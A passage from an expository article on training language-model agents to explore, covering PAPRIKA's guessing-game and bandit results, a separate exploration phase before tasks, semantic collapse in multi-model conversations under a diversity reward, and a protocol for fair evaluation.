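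The guessing games give clearer evidence of better exploration. After training on all ten groups, the model needed fewer turns on average in every group where the number of turns could vary. In twenty questions, fewer turns usually means more informative questions. But the improvement was uneven. In one game where the answer was "orca", the trained model established that the animal was a mammal and later wasted a turn asking whether it was a shark.

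Transfer to the other held-out groups also varied, and performance on Mastermind hardly improved. When Tajwar and colleagues tested the PAPRIKA model on the standard bandit from Krishnamurthy and colleagues, which counts regret throughout the run, it beat the untrained model when there were few options, but the advantage disappeared as the number grew. An agent that improves on one version of a bandit may therefore not keep that improvement on a larger version with a different goal.

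As a control, Tajwar and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 100,000 ordinary conversations between people and GPT-4, and it became worse at the tasks. More practice with multi-turn text therefore cannot explain PAPRIKA's gains, which seem to depend on training on tasks where seeking information helps. Variety in the training probably matters too, as it did for the agents that used planted solutions more often after broader fine-tuning.

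### Exploring before the task begins

*Look Before You Leap* trains exploration as a separate activity. Some training attempts have a task and earn the usual reward for success. Others have no task and are rewarded for the share of checkpoints, such as rooms, objects and possible uses, that the agent discovers. GRPO compares each kind of attempt only with others of its kind, so the two rewards never compete within a group, whereas the prediction reward in the Dark Room study did compete with the task reward. Updates for one activity can still affect the other.

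At test time, the agent explores for a fixed number of steps, writes a summary of what it found, and then receives the task with the summary in its prompt. It needs the list of checkpoints only during training, so it can be deployed without a bonus. The paper reports wider coverage, higher task success and more robustness than training on task reward alone. The tests cover household tasks, science experiments, a crafting game and a harder variant of the household simulator.

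The variant is evidence of robustness to a changed environment, but weaker evidence than an environment with unfamiliar commands and rules would provide. The exploration phase uses steps that an ordinary agent could spend on the task. If exploration takes 100 steps, a fair comparison would give the ordinary agent 100 extra steps or another attempt.

### Whether the effect lasts

An agent may explore more at the start of a run and then fall back into a routine. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a setting without tasks. Three copies of a model talked to one another for 200 rounds. Their vocabulary kept growing, but their conversations stayed close in meaning to where they had started.

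Kong and colleagues tried 13 remedies, including a diversity reward applied to Qwen-7B during the conversation. At each turn, the model wrote six candidate replies. The reward was higher for replies that differed in meaning from the previous two rounds, from the first three rounds and from what the other copies of the model were saying. They then measured the distance in meaning between the later text and two reference points, where 0 means identical meaning.

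| Reference point | Extra distance with the diversity reward | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 to 10 | 0.403 | 0.00004 |
| Rounds 11 to 20 | 0.094 | 0.338 |

The reward moved the conversation away from its starting point, but there was no clear sign of further widening after that, though three runs may have been too few to detect a modest later effect. The transcripts are more informative. They show that the models ended up repeating a small set of often meaningless words. Because each run repeated different words, the distance between runs rose by 0.259, and anyone measuring only that distance would have recorded a success.

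The reward had no term for coherence or for completing anything, so it did not stop the models from drifting into nonsense. The way training compared replies may also have kept the models producing nonsense, because once all six candidates repeated the same words, there was no better reply to reinforce.

This result shows why the choice of reference point matters. In a household task, the equivalent check is to count new locations in the second half of the run as well as in the whole run. The result doesn't show that exploration bonuses fade in general, because in agent tasks, unlike conversations without a goal, the environment supplies new information.

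### A minimal protocol

1. Divide the tasks into families before training and hold out at least two. One should be a close relative of the training tasks and the other should have different actions and rules. Also hold out longer runs, more options and noisier payoffs within the training families.
2. Train a baseline on task reward only, with the same starting model, number of attempts, updates and normalisation.
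3. Train each version with at least three random seeds and report every seed. One seed can mislead badly, as the 8B runs with the auxiliary loss in the Dark Room study showed.
4. Fix the weights, remove the bonus from the prompt and test all agents on the same tasks. Count exploration phases and repeated attempts towards one shared budget of steps.
5. Report task success and coverage for every family, including coverage in the second half of the run. In a bandit, add suffix failures. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 runs per agent, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.
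6. If the agent will keep learning after deployment, continue training on task reward alone and repeat the tests.

The main result is the difference between the trained agent and the baseline on each held-out task family. If both success and coverage are higher there, the agent has probably learned a way of exploring that carries over. Higher success with unchanged coverage points to better exploitation, or to better-chosen actions like those PAPRIKA learned in twenty questions. To tell these apart, the tester can give both agents the same ready-made observations and ask each for a final decision. If the trained agent decides no better than the baseline, its advantage comes from the information it chose to gather.
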